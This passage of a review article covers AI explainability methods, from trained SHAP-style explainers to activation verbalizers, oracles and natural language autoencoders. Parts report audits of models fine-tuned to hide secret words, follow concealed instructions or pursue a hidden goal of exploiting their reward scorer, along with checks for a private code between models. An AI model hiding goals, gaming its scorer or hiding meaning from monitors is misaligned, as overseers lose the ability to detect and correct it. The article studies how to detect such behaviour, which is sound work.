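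The answer fits less well with how they trained and tested ExplainerPFN. SHAP software normally calculates off-manifold values. If theirs did too, the correlations in the table partly measure something that ExplainerPFN has no way to infer. The problem should be worst where features are nearly interchangeable. ExplainerPFN did badly on the abalone data, where the average correlation between features is 0.89. But it did even worse on the flags data, where the average is only 0.15, so the problem cannot be the whole explanation.

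The objection is most serious for audits. If postcode is closely correlated with ethnicity in the records, ExplainerPFN cannot determine which of the two a lender's model uses. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend it mainly for triage, not as a substitute for methods with access to the model.

### A new target model

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, tested whether an explainer trained for one image classifier works on another. Their explainer takes a photograph and a class and produces a heatmap. Its training loss is essentially

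loss = deletion score − insertion score

so it learns directly to do well on these two tests. Both scores depend on the order in which the heatmap ranks the regions, and an order changes in sudden jumps, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The researchers therefore use a soft ranking, in which a region can be partly among the top ten.

Training the explainer took about four and a half hours on four graphics processors. It then produces a heatmap in 0.016 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for MDA, which searches for the best ranking separately for each image. Including training, the explainer takes less total time than MDA after about 1,200 heatmaps.

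The transfer test used two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, whose patches are 16 and 32 pixels wide. Schinagl and colleagues applied the explainer trained for each model to the other, using only correctly classified photographs. They also tried refining the explainer for each photograph with three training steps that use the new target model's gradients. The main score is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. A second score also reflects the size of the attributions, not just their order.

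| Model explained | Explainer trained for | Refinement | Insertion minus deletion | Size-sensitive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | None | 0.715 | 0.471 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | None | 0.650 | 0.417 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Three steps | 0.739 | 0.427 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | None | 0.723 | 0.589 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | None | 0.683 | 0.544 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | Three steps | 0.737 | 0.590 |

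Without refinement, the main score fell by 9% and 6% when each explainer was applied to the other model. Heatmaps that MDA had optimised for one model lost 24% and 14% when applied to the other. With refinement, the transferred explainers scored slightly higher than unrefined explainers trained for the target model. But this comparison favours the transferred explainers, because refinement also improves those trained for the target model. In a closely matching test, the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 reached 0.756 after three refinement steps, compared with 0.739 for the transferred explainer.

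The result without refinement is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. The borrowed explainer receives the photograph and the class but nothing else from the new model, so like ExplainerPFN it cannot respond to differences in how two models reach the same answer. It does well if both models rely on the same parts of the image. This is likely for two closely related transformers on correctly classified photographs, because both probably rely on the object. The test does not show how well the explainer would work for a less similar model.

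Another experiment by Schinagl and colleagues shows that an explainer trained for one model can mislead when applied to another. They fine-tuned a copy of ViT-B/16 on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and the copy learned to use the circle as a shortcut. When applied to the copy, the original model's explainer highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, which was plausible but missed the circle. Over up to five refinement steps, the heatmap moved towards the circle. The experiment offers example images rather than a measured success rate, but it suggests that refinement can correct an explainer's mistakes as well as make small improvements. Refinement requires the new model's gradients and takes about half a second per image on ViT-B/16, over 30 times as long as a single pass.

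The training procedure is more portable than any one trained explainer. Schinagl and colleagues used it unchanged to train an explainer for a convolutional network, but they list the need to retrain for each new target model as a limitation.

### When the explainer fails and the model does not

A trained explainer can fail on an input that the target model handles well because the two networks learned from different examples. For the farmer whose lender trained its explainer only on city applicants, let the model be

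f = 0.3 × income + 0.5 × land

with a reference input of (0, 0). No city applicant owns any land, so its correct share was zero in every training case, and an explainer that always gives land a share of zero has a perfect training record. For a farmer with an income of 1 and land of 1, the model correctly outputs 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.5, but the explainer returns 0.3 and 0.

This particular error is easy to detect. The shares should add up to 0.8, the difference between the model's outputs for the farmer and for the reference, but they add up to only 0.3. FastSHAP has an optional correction that divides any gap equally among the features, which would change the shares to 0.55 and 0.25. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction always brings the estimates closer to the true values overall, and it does so here. But it also makes income look more important than land and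 removes the discrepancy that would have alerted the lender, so it is worth recording the gap before correcting it. Even a gap of zero doesn't show that the shares are correct, because errors in different shares can cancel out.

Trained explainers also fail on ordinary inputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a lukewarm pizza review that a language model classified as negative. A slow, accurate calculation identified "not amazing" as a reason, but the trained explainer missed it and wrongly highlighted "Better than". To find such cases, they propose either training the explainer several times from different random starting points and measuring how much the explanations vary, or training another network to predict the explainer's error. In their experiments, both methods came close to the best possible ranking of explanations by quality.

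Those experiments used held-out cases from the same data, and neither warning is guaranteed to work for the farmer. The retrained explainers could all learn to give land a share of zero, in which case they would agree and give no warning. A network that predicts errors would have learned only from city applicants, for whom ignoring land was never a mistake.

The more reliable check is to recalculate some explanations with a slow method, including some for unusual applicants. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this for the cases that their warnings flag, then take a weighted average of the recalculated explanation and the trained explainer's. For the pizza review, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07. But recalculating requires queries to the target model, so this check is impossible for someone who has only a table of past predictions, which is the situation ExplainerPFN was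 designed for.

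## Language models that answer questions about activations

FastSHAP and similar explainers only estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Suppose the lender adds a chatbot and wants to know whether the chatbot is treating a customer as a fraudster. Those estimates cannot answer that question, but an activation verbalizer might, because it is a language model that describes activations, or answers questions about them, in ordinary language.

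A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes an activation, a vector of thousands of numbers that later layers use to choose the next token. The verbalizer receives some of these vectors but not the text that produced them. An unusual vector can therefore be a new input for the verbalizer even if the text is ordinary.

### From Patchscopes to LatentQA

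The simplest verbalizer is the target model itself. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, showed how to make a language model describe its own activations without any training:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the activation h from one token at one layer.
2. Convert h, if necessary, to suit the model that will read it.
3. Start running the reading model on a second prompt, such as "The capital of ? is".
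4. At a chosen layer, replace the activation of the "?" with the converted h, and let the model finish the sentence.

If h comes from the word "France", the model may continue with "Paris". When one model does both jobs, step 2 can leave h unchanged. On twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the method beat probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) on six and did about as well on five. It can also show how an activation develops from layer to layer. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", early layers gave descriptions of Great Britain and then of the Great Depression, and only later layers gave a description of the king.

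Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the replacement can add information. For example, the reading model may name the capital when given the activation for "France" even if the activation doesn't contain that name, because the later layers can supply it.

The reading model has also never processed such a vector in such a position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, calls this an out-of-distribution problem and presents LatentQA as a way to address it. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a reading model on activations paired with questions and answers. They knew the right answers because they controlled the target model's input. For example, a conversation might begin with an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. Some of the activations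 come only from the user's later message, which does not contain the instruction, so the reading model has to detect the instruction's effect on how the target model processes that message.

### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a verbalizer that could answer questions very different from those in its training data. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the activations' layer number, one "?" per activation, and a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

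The oracle runs normally through its first two layers. At each "?", the researchers then add the activation to what the oracle has computed:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is the activation to explain, hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at the i-th "?", and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose hᵢ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and vᵢ is (0, 200). The formula reduces vᵢ to its direction, (0, 1), multiplies that by 5 and adds the result to hᵢ, giving (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result. This lets one oracle take vectors of very different lengths, but it discards any information in the length. Pan and colleagues had replaced the oracle's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the activations at the "?" placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

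The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions about the assistant's instructions, using data from Pan and colleagues |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Reproduce the tokens just before or just after the activations |

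Context prediction needs no human labels, because the answers come from the text itself. Half of the texts used for this task came from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The researchers built oracles for three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, and for Anthropic's closed model Claude Haiku 3.5. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for the Qwen model and 90 GPU-hours for the much larger Llama model.

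### Secrets that the input text does not contain

A vendor could fine-tune the lender's chatbot, training it further on a small set of examples, so that it steers customers towards expensive loans. To detect this, an auditor's oracle would have to interpret activations from a network with altered parameters and report a fact that is present only in those parameters, not in any customer's message. Both tasks would be new to an oracle trained on the original chatbot's activations, with questions whose answers could always be worked out from the surrounding text.

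Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 versions of Gemma, each fine-tuned by other researchers to help a player guess a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. They gave each model a prompt demanding the word, recorded its activations as it read the prompt, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though the earlier methods used procedures tuned by hand for each task.

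The result depends heavily on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions found the word 4.4% of the time when it received activations from every token, but 21.6% of the time when it received only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. Choosing the right token helped as much as adding the rest of the training data. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this choice would be difficult in a real audit, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

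In another test, a Llama model received an extra instruction written in base64, a simple code, and followed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is weaker evidence about secrets held in a model's parameters, because the instruction is in the prompt and anyone who recognises the code can decode it. In a third test, the oracle had to identify the gender that a model had learned to assume its user had, and it was right about 97% of the time. The oracle beat every earlier method that uses the model's internals on all three tests, but a method that only prompts the model did better on one of them.

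The oracle could also describe the difference between two activations, a kind of vector it was not trained on. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of copies fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, using a harmless request for a joke as the prompt. An auditing program using the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, enough to identify the topic of the fine-tuning. A specialised method did equally well, but needed tuning for each task.

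### Held-out questions and the mix of training data

A less demanding test used seven classification tasks outside the training data, such as identifying the language of a sentence or deciding whether a headline was about China. The oracles received one activation from near the end of each text. They did better than untrained models, which scored close to chance, though perhaps only because of how the prompts were worded. The oracles also worked on activations from layers not used in training, as long as those layers lay between trained ones. Activations from the first tenth of the network gave much worse results.

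Adding each kind of task to the training data usually helped. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. But it also contained more examples, so Karvonen and colleagues trained three oracles on the Qwen model to separate diversity from quantity:

| Training data | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and classification | 400,000 | Baseline |
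| All three tasks | 400,000 | Better than the baseline on most measures |
| All three tasks | 1,000,000 | Best overall |

Both diversity and quantity therefore seem to matter. However, the experiment varied diversity only by adding a third task, context prediction, and a different task might have helped less.

### Does the verbalizer only recover the text?

Someone who asks a verbalizer about a model usually has the text that the model read, so they learn nothing new from an answer that only repeats or interprets that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that earlier tests of verbalizers could not rule out this kind of answer.

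Those tests included questions such as which currency the United States uses. A verbalizer could answer by finding "dollar" in the target model's activations, or by recovering only "United States" and supplying the currency from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which received the text but no activations. Averaged over six sets of questions, this copy and the verbalizer trained on LatentQA data were each right 64% of the time, while Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With another model, Ministral, the ordinary copy was more accurate than both verbalizers.

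They also trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. That Llama matched or beat the LatentQA verbalizer on four of the six sets and did worse on the two about athletes. Text recovery and general knowledge could therefore account for most of the earlier success.

Li and colleagues designed a test, PersonaQA, in which the verbalizer can't get the answer from the prompt or from its own knowledge. They fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people, so that the facts were in its parameters, then gave it a prompt containing only a person's name. According to Karvonen and colleagues, LatentQA verbalizers did only slightly better than chance on this test, and the difference was not statistically significant.

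Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people, each with a country and favourites such as a food, a sport and a board game. They shuffled these attributes so that none could be guessed from a name, and fine-tuned each model on 500 short texts about each person. The prompt was "My name is" followed by the name, and the oracle had to answer questions such as what the person's favourite food was. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data.

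This is good evidence that the oracle reads something beyond the text. Perfect recovery of the prompt would yield only a name, and the oracle began as a copy of the original model, which had never read about these people. But the effect is small. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of the same questions correctly when asked directly. Limitations in the models themselves may partly explain the oracle's low score, since their accuracy fell to about 55% on yes-or-no versions of the questions, where guessing gives 50%. In a related dataset, even probes trained for the purpose reached only 25%.

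The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. All its training mixtures gave about the same result, so this higher figure does not show that diverse training helped. The researchers also inserted activations and trained the network differently for the Claude oracle, which makes a direct comparison with the open models unreliable.

### An answer even when the oracle is guessing

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle frequently guesses wrong. They did not train it to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low. It therefore does not meet the novelty requirement in the strict sense. Given an activation unlike anything in its training data, the oracle returns a sentence as fluent as any other, much as EXPLAIN returned its usual three numbers for the applicant who made four million. An auditor could ask the oracle whether an input is unusual, but it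 was not trained to answer that question.

The results in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this admission. The researchers gave several verbalizers the last activation from each short text and asked one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. With activations from a Llama model, the activation oracle answered 99.9% of the questions but scored only 0.42 out of 1 on average. Patchscopes answered 98.9% and scored 0.03.

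A question can itself prompt a made-up answer. When researchers at Anthropic asked one of their oracles about a model's reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, the answer contained a made-up reason about memorable brand names. Simple rewording also changed the oracle's test scores by up to ten percentage points, although these oracles had less varied training than those of Karvonen and colleagues.

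Zhao and colleagues suggest that one model reconstruct the text from the activation without seeing any question, and that a second model answer questions using only the reconstruction. A person can then compare the reconstruction with the original to see which details are wrong. Their best version scored 0.62 on the Llama activations and answered 89% of the questions. The comparison favours it because the model that scored the answers had also supplied the rewards in training. The method also has the limitation that Li and colleagues criticised, since reconstructing the text does not require a verbalizer to mention a secret word that the text does not contain.

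### Learning to describe activations without questions

Training an oracle to answer questions requires examples with known answers, and researchers rarely know what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for them by training two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only z and has to produce the original activation. Both models train to reduce

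loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The verbalizer earns a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor comes closer to h, while the reconstructor learns from the descriptions it receives.

Untrained copies of the target model produced nonsense when used as verbalizers. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured the quality of the result by the fraction of variance explained:

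FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructions give 0.15, then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

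An autoencoder can also reveal something nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

In another experiment, an auditing program investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With descriptions from an autoencoder, the program could discover the goal without access to the documents that had taught the model about the flaws. The autoencoder had not been trained on these documents either, but it began as a copy of the modified model, so its parameters already held the information. Unlike PersonaQA, the audit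 therefore does not rule out that the autoencoder's descriptions drew on knowledge in its own parameters.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested unfamiliar vectors in a more controlled way. They added two activations and subtracted a third, as in the analogy "king − man + woman = queen". No model had produced the resulting vector by reading a text. At the most informative position, the descriptions still named the expected fourth word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

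Researchers also applied the autoencoders, without retraining, to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. By describing the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, the autoencoders recovered most of the secret words in the guessing game. They did worse than the best specialised methods at detecting models fine-tuned on harmful advice.

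### Useful descriptions full of unsupported claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many specific claims in the descriptions were false. For a text about a Korean dynasty, a description might correctly mention the dynasty but name a chronicle that isn't in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

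Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model answered questions about the source text using only the description. Another split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text:

| Model described | Correct answers about the text | Claims the text does not support or contradicts |
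|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even if it is mostly unsupported. For example, one text stated that a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader learns correctly that the text gives somebody's real name, but every name in the description is wrong.

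The percentages in the last column measure how often the text fails to support a claim, not how often the claim is wrong about the model's internal state. If a model has planned to end a line with "rabbit", a description that reports the plan could count as unsupported because the word is not yet in the text, though this would not explain invented names.

Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate on Claude models. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes this to FVE comparing vectors rather than claims. A false name can help the reconstructor if it makes the reconstructed vector resemble the activation for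 a passage about names.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward to reflect how well a description narrows down the whole range of possible activations, not just their average. This reduced the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on Apertus.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an autoencoder could separate a true description of an activation from a false one. The test compared which description the reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the original activation. The true description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with a description from a different conversation. When the two descriptions differed by a single false claim, the true one produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result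 is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

In this test, Denamganaï treated the autoencoder's original description as true, but the results of Lek and colleagues suggest that the description would often already contain false claims. If so, the judge may have been comparing two inaccurate descriptions, one with an extra error.

### When longer training makes an autoencoder less useful

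Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests closer to an auditor's work. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and examined, among other things, whether the descriptions revealed a blog author's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language.

These tests bear on the objection that verbalizers merely recover the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B each question in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or a few descriptions of its own activations. For nearly every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had extracted from the text but could not readily report. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with access to such a model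 would gain less from the descriptions.

All the scores rose steeply during the first 100 of 500 training steps, but then they diverged:

| Test | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Naming the secret word in the guessing game | Kept improving for most of training |
| Naming a concept inserted into the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Blog author's age | Little change |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
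| Period of a book | Declined |
| Method used to solve a mathematics problem | Declined |

Reconstruction continued to improve while the last two scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions have limited room, and that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. Where scores stayed flat, the activations may contain no more relevant information. The question about hints, for example, is about what the model would have answered without the hint, and its activations may not represent that. An auditor who chose the version with the highest FVE would therefore sometimes choose one that is worse for the task.

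Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding 50 training steps that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. Most other scores stayed about the same, although the autoencoder became less sensitive to inserted concepts. Applying this reward throughout training had made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge could assess only claims that the text confirms or refutes, so the reward does not directly encourage accuracy about the plans or beliefs of the model being described.

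## One language model explaining another

Karvonen and colleagues built each of their oracles from a copy of the model it describes, and the natural language autoencoders also began as copies of their targets. A lender that replaces its chatbot would therefore have to train a new verbalizer, and a very large chatbot would need a very large one. Using one small verbalizer for every chatbot would be cheaper. But a model may be able to explain itself better than any other model can, in which case a shared verbalizer would be somewhat less accurate.

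### Why one model cannot simply read another's activations

Activations often differ in length between models. They have 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. Even activations of the same length differ in meaning between models, because each model learns its own way of representing information.

Suppose model A's activations have two numbers, one for how angry a text is and one for how formal. Model B's have three, with formality in the first place and twice the anger in the third. A complaint with anger 1 and formality 2 is then (1, 2) in A and (2, 0, 2) in B. The matrix Π with rows (0, 1), (0, 0) and (2, 0) converts one into the other:

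Π(1, 2) = (2, 0, 2)

Real models rarely store each property in a separate number, so nobody can write such a map by hand. Researchers can learn one by running both models on the same texts and reducing the average distance between B's activations and the converted activations from A. A map from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B model has about 34 million numbers.

An adapter is a learned component that converts vectors into a form a language model can read. It can be a single matrix or a small network. Adapters can be useful even within one model. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes a self-interpretation method that trains only the adapter and leaves the language model unchanged.

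### Does a model explain itself best?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They fine-tuned language models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

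| Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | Existing descriptions of the target's features |
| How would the output change if an activation from another text replaced this one? | Making the replacement and running the target |
| How would the output change without this part of the input? | Removing that part and running the target |

A feature here is a direction in activation space learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few such directions. In "self-explanation", a fine-tuned copy of the target model explains the original, which stays fixed.

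For the first question, the explainer receives a vector v from layer ℓ in place of a word and learns to write its description. Its loss is

loss = −average of log p(correct description | Π_ℓ v, ℓ)

A target model that explains itself needs no map Π. The other models in the table below that use a map learned a separate one for each layer while learning the task.

The researchers tested the explainers on Llama-3.1-8B, using features held back from training and full activations. For the features, a language model judged how closely each description matched the feature's existing description. For full activations, another language model used the description to predict where in a text the vector would be active, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

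| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Held-out features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, random initial map | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial map | – | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
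| Copying the description of the nearest training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | – | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Qwen is only 5.9 points behind Llama on held-out features but 28.6 points behind on full activations. The two results were scored differently, but that doesn't explain the larger gap, because Qwen is just 4.5 points behind on held-out features when the correlation measure is used. Full activations are out-of-distribution inputs for all these explainers, which trained only on dictionary features. Llama handled these inputs, while Qwen did worse than copying the nearest description and worse than a Llama with no training. This is probably because Qwen's map, learned only from features, converts other vectors badly. Testing only on familiar kinds of vector would have made Qwen look like a nearly adequate substitute.

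### How much of the gap is poor alignment?

The clearest evidence comes from the 70B model. In one version, the researchers trained its map to bring the two models' activations together before teaching it to write descriptions. This raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, closing more than half of its gap to self-explanation. On held-out features, it closed about four-fifths of the gap. The explainer was the same model in both versions, so the improvement cannot come from special knowledge of the target.

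The rest of the gap could reflect privileged access or incomplete alignment, since similarity reached only 21%. Qwen's scores are harder to interpret because its activations are almost unrelated to Llama's, despite having the same number of dimensions, and the researchers report no result for Qwen with a pre-trained map. The difference between 49.7 and 21.1 is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model gains from explaining itself.

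A model other than the target can be the best explainer. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on held-out features, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues think that instruction tuning added abilities that mattered more than the slight loss of alignment with the target. For describing features, the results support the claim that an explainer does better if its activations resemble the target's, which is weaker than the hypothesis.

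They also found that with only 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66%. Alignment could explain this difference too, since Qwen had to learn the map as well as the task.

### An advantage that does not depend on activations

The third kind of question needs no map, because the explainer receives only text. The researchers gave the target multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. These are the percentages of fully correct predictions:

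| Target | Explained by Qwen3-8B | Explained by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 63.8 |

Each model was better at explaining itself, and poor alignment cannot be the reason. Results on the second kind of question also support this. Qwen correctly predicted 64.0% of the effects of replacing its own activations, and 59.9% when it was trained without the replacement activation. Llama, which was trained with it, predicted 54.1%. Most of Qwen's advantage here evidently came from something other than reading the vector.

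The simplest explanation is that a copy of Qwen tends to give the same answers as Qwen. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, the copy can answer the question itself and report the result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses this possibility, known as self-simulation, in connection with earlier research. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation is privileged access, because an outsider could not recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But they argue that it is not introspection in a strong sense, since the model need not represent anything about its own internal states.

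In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of such an advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how it had behaved before training, and the training slightly changed its behaviour. When the old and new behaviour on questions with hints called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. Even when all the training examples described Llama's behaviour instead, the explanations fitted the model's own behaviour best, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The effect depended on an extra penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original, and without it the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

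The advantage also appears in explanations that models write without such training. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations help more in predicting its behaviour than explanations from other model families, even stronger ones. But in an experiment cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their output is, than that of other models.

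Self-simulation has limited practical value for a lender. To find out whether the chatbot would have answered differently without a customer's age, the lender can delete the age and run the chatbot again. This takes one more query and gives the actual answer, whereas even Qwen's explanations of itself were wrong about one time in six.

### A shared verbalizer with exchangeable adapters

If poor alignment is the main obstacle to reading another model's activations, a better adapter should remove much of that obstacle. Zhao, He and colleagues took this approach in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026). Their system, UAV, uses one language model, the decoder, to answer questions about activations from many target models, called donors. It has a separate adapter for each donor and for each layer of a donor.

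The adapter turns one activation into a series of vectors that the decoder takes as input in place of words. In the main setup, it converts an activation of 4,096 numbers from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B into 64 vectors of 2,560 numbers for Qwen3-4B. The adapter is a small attention network with about 241 million parameters, so it can learn conversions that a single matrix cannot.

Training has two stages:

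1. The decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can reconstruct the donor's text. The loss is −average of log p(next token | adapter's vectors, earlier tokens).
2. The adapter and a small set of added weights in the decoder train together on about 951,000 questions and answers about the texts.

For another donor, the researchers can repeat both stages or use what they call adapter-only transfer. This trains only a new adapter and keeps the decoder and its added weights fixed after training on the first donor.

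They compared UAV with adapted versions of the activation oracle and LatentQA, each reading its own model's activations. The test had 1,500 questions about topics, tone, facts and the gist of short texts. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how similar in meaning an answer is to the reference answer, with higher being better:

| Donor | Method | All questions | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
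| Qwen3-4B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder | 0.344 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-4B | UAV, decoder tuned on Llama, new adapter only | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3-4B | Activation oracle | 0.234 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-4B | LatentQA | 0.327 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV, Llama-3.1-8B decoder | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV, decoder tuned on Qwen, new adapter only | 0.346 | 0.381 |
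| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation oracle | 0.362 | 0.397 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LatentQA | 0.370 | 0.408 |

UAV clearly beats the oracle and slightly beats LatentQA on Qwen's activations. On Llama's activations, the Qwen decoder does about as well as the two methods that use Llama to interpret its own activations, and adapter-only transfer does a little worse. The same Qwen decoder also worked on Gemma-3-4B (0.354), Gemma-3-12B (0.355) and Yi-1.5-34B (0.377), with both stages repeated for each donor.

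All these scores are low in absolute terms. Two language models judged a sample of the answers UAV gave with Qwen3-4B reading itself. On factual questions, they rated 64–70% of answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24–30% at least partly right about the details. For example, one source text reported that Syria was moving its security forces out of parts of Lebanon, but UAV's answer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp.

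### Self-decoding and cross-decoding

Self-decoding uses the same model as donor and decoder, while cross-decoding uses two different models. For Llama, self-decoding scored 0.010 higher than cross-decoding with Qwen3-4B, a difference of borderline statistical significance. For Gemma-3-4B, neither was reliably better. Self-decoding had a fairly consistent advantage on factual questions, where a small conversion error can turn one name into another.

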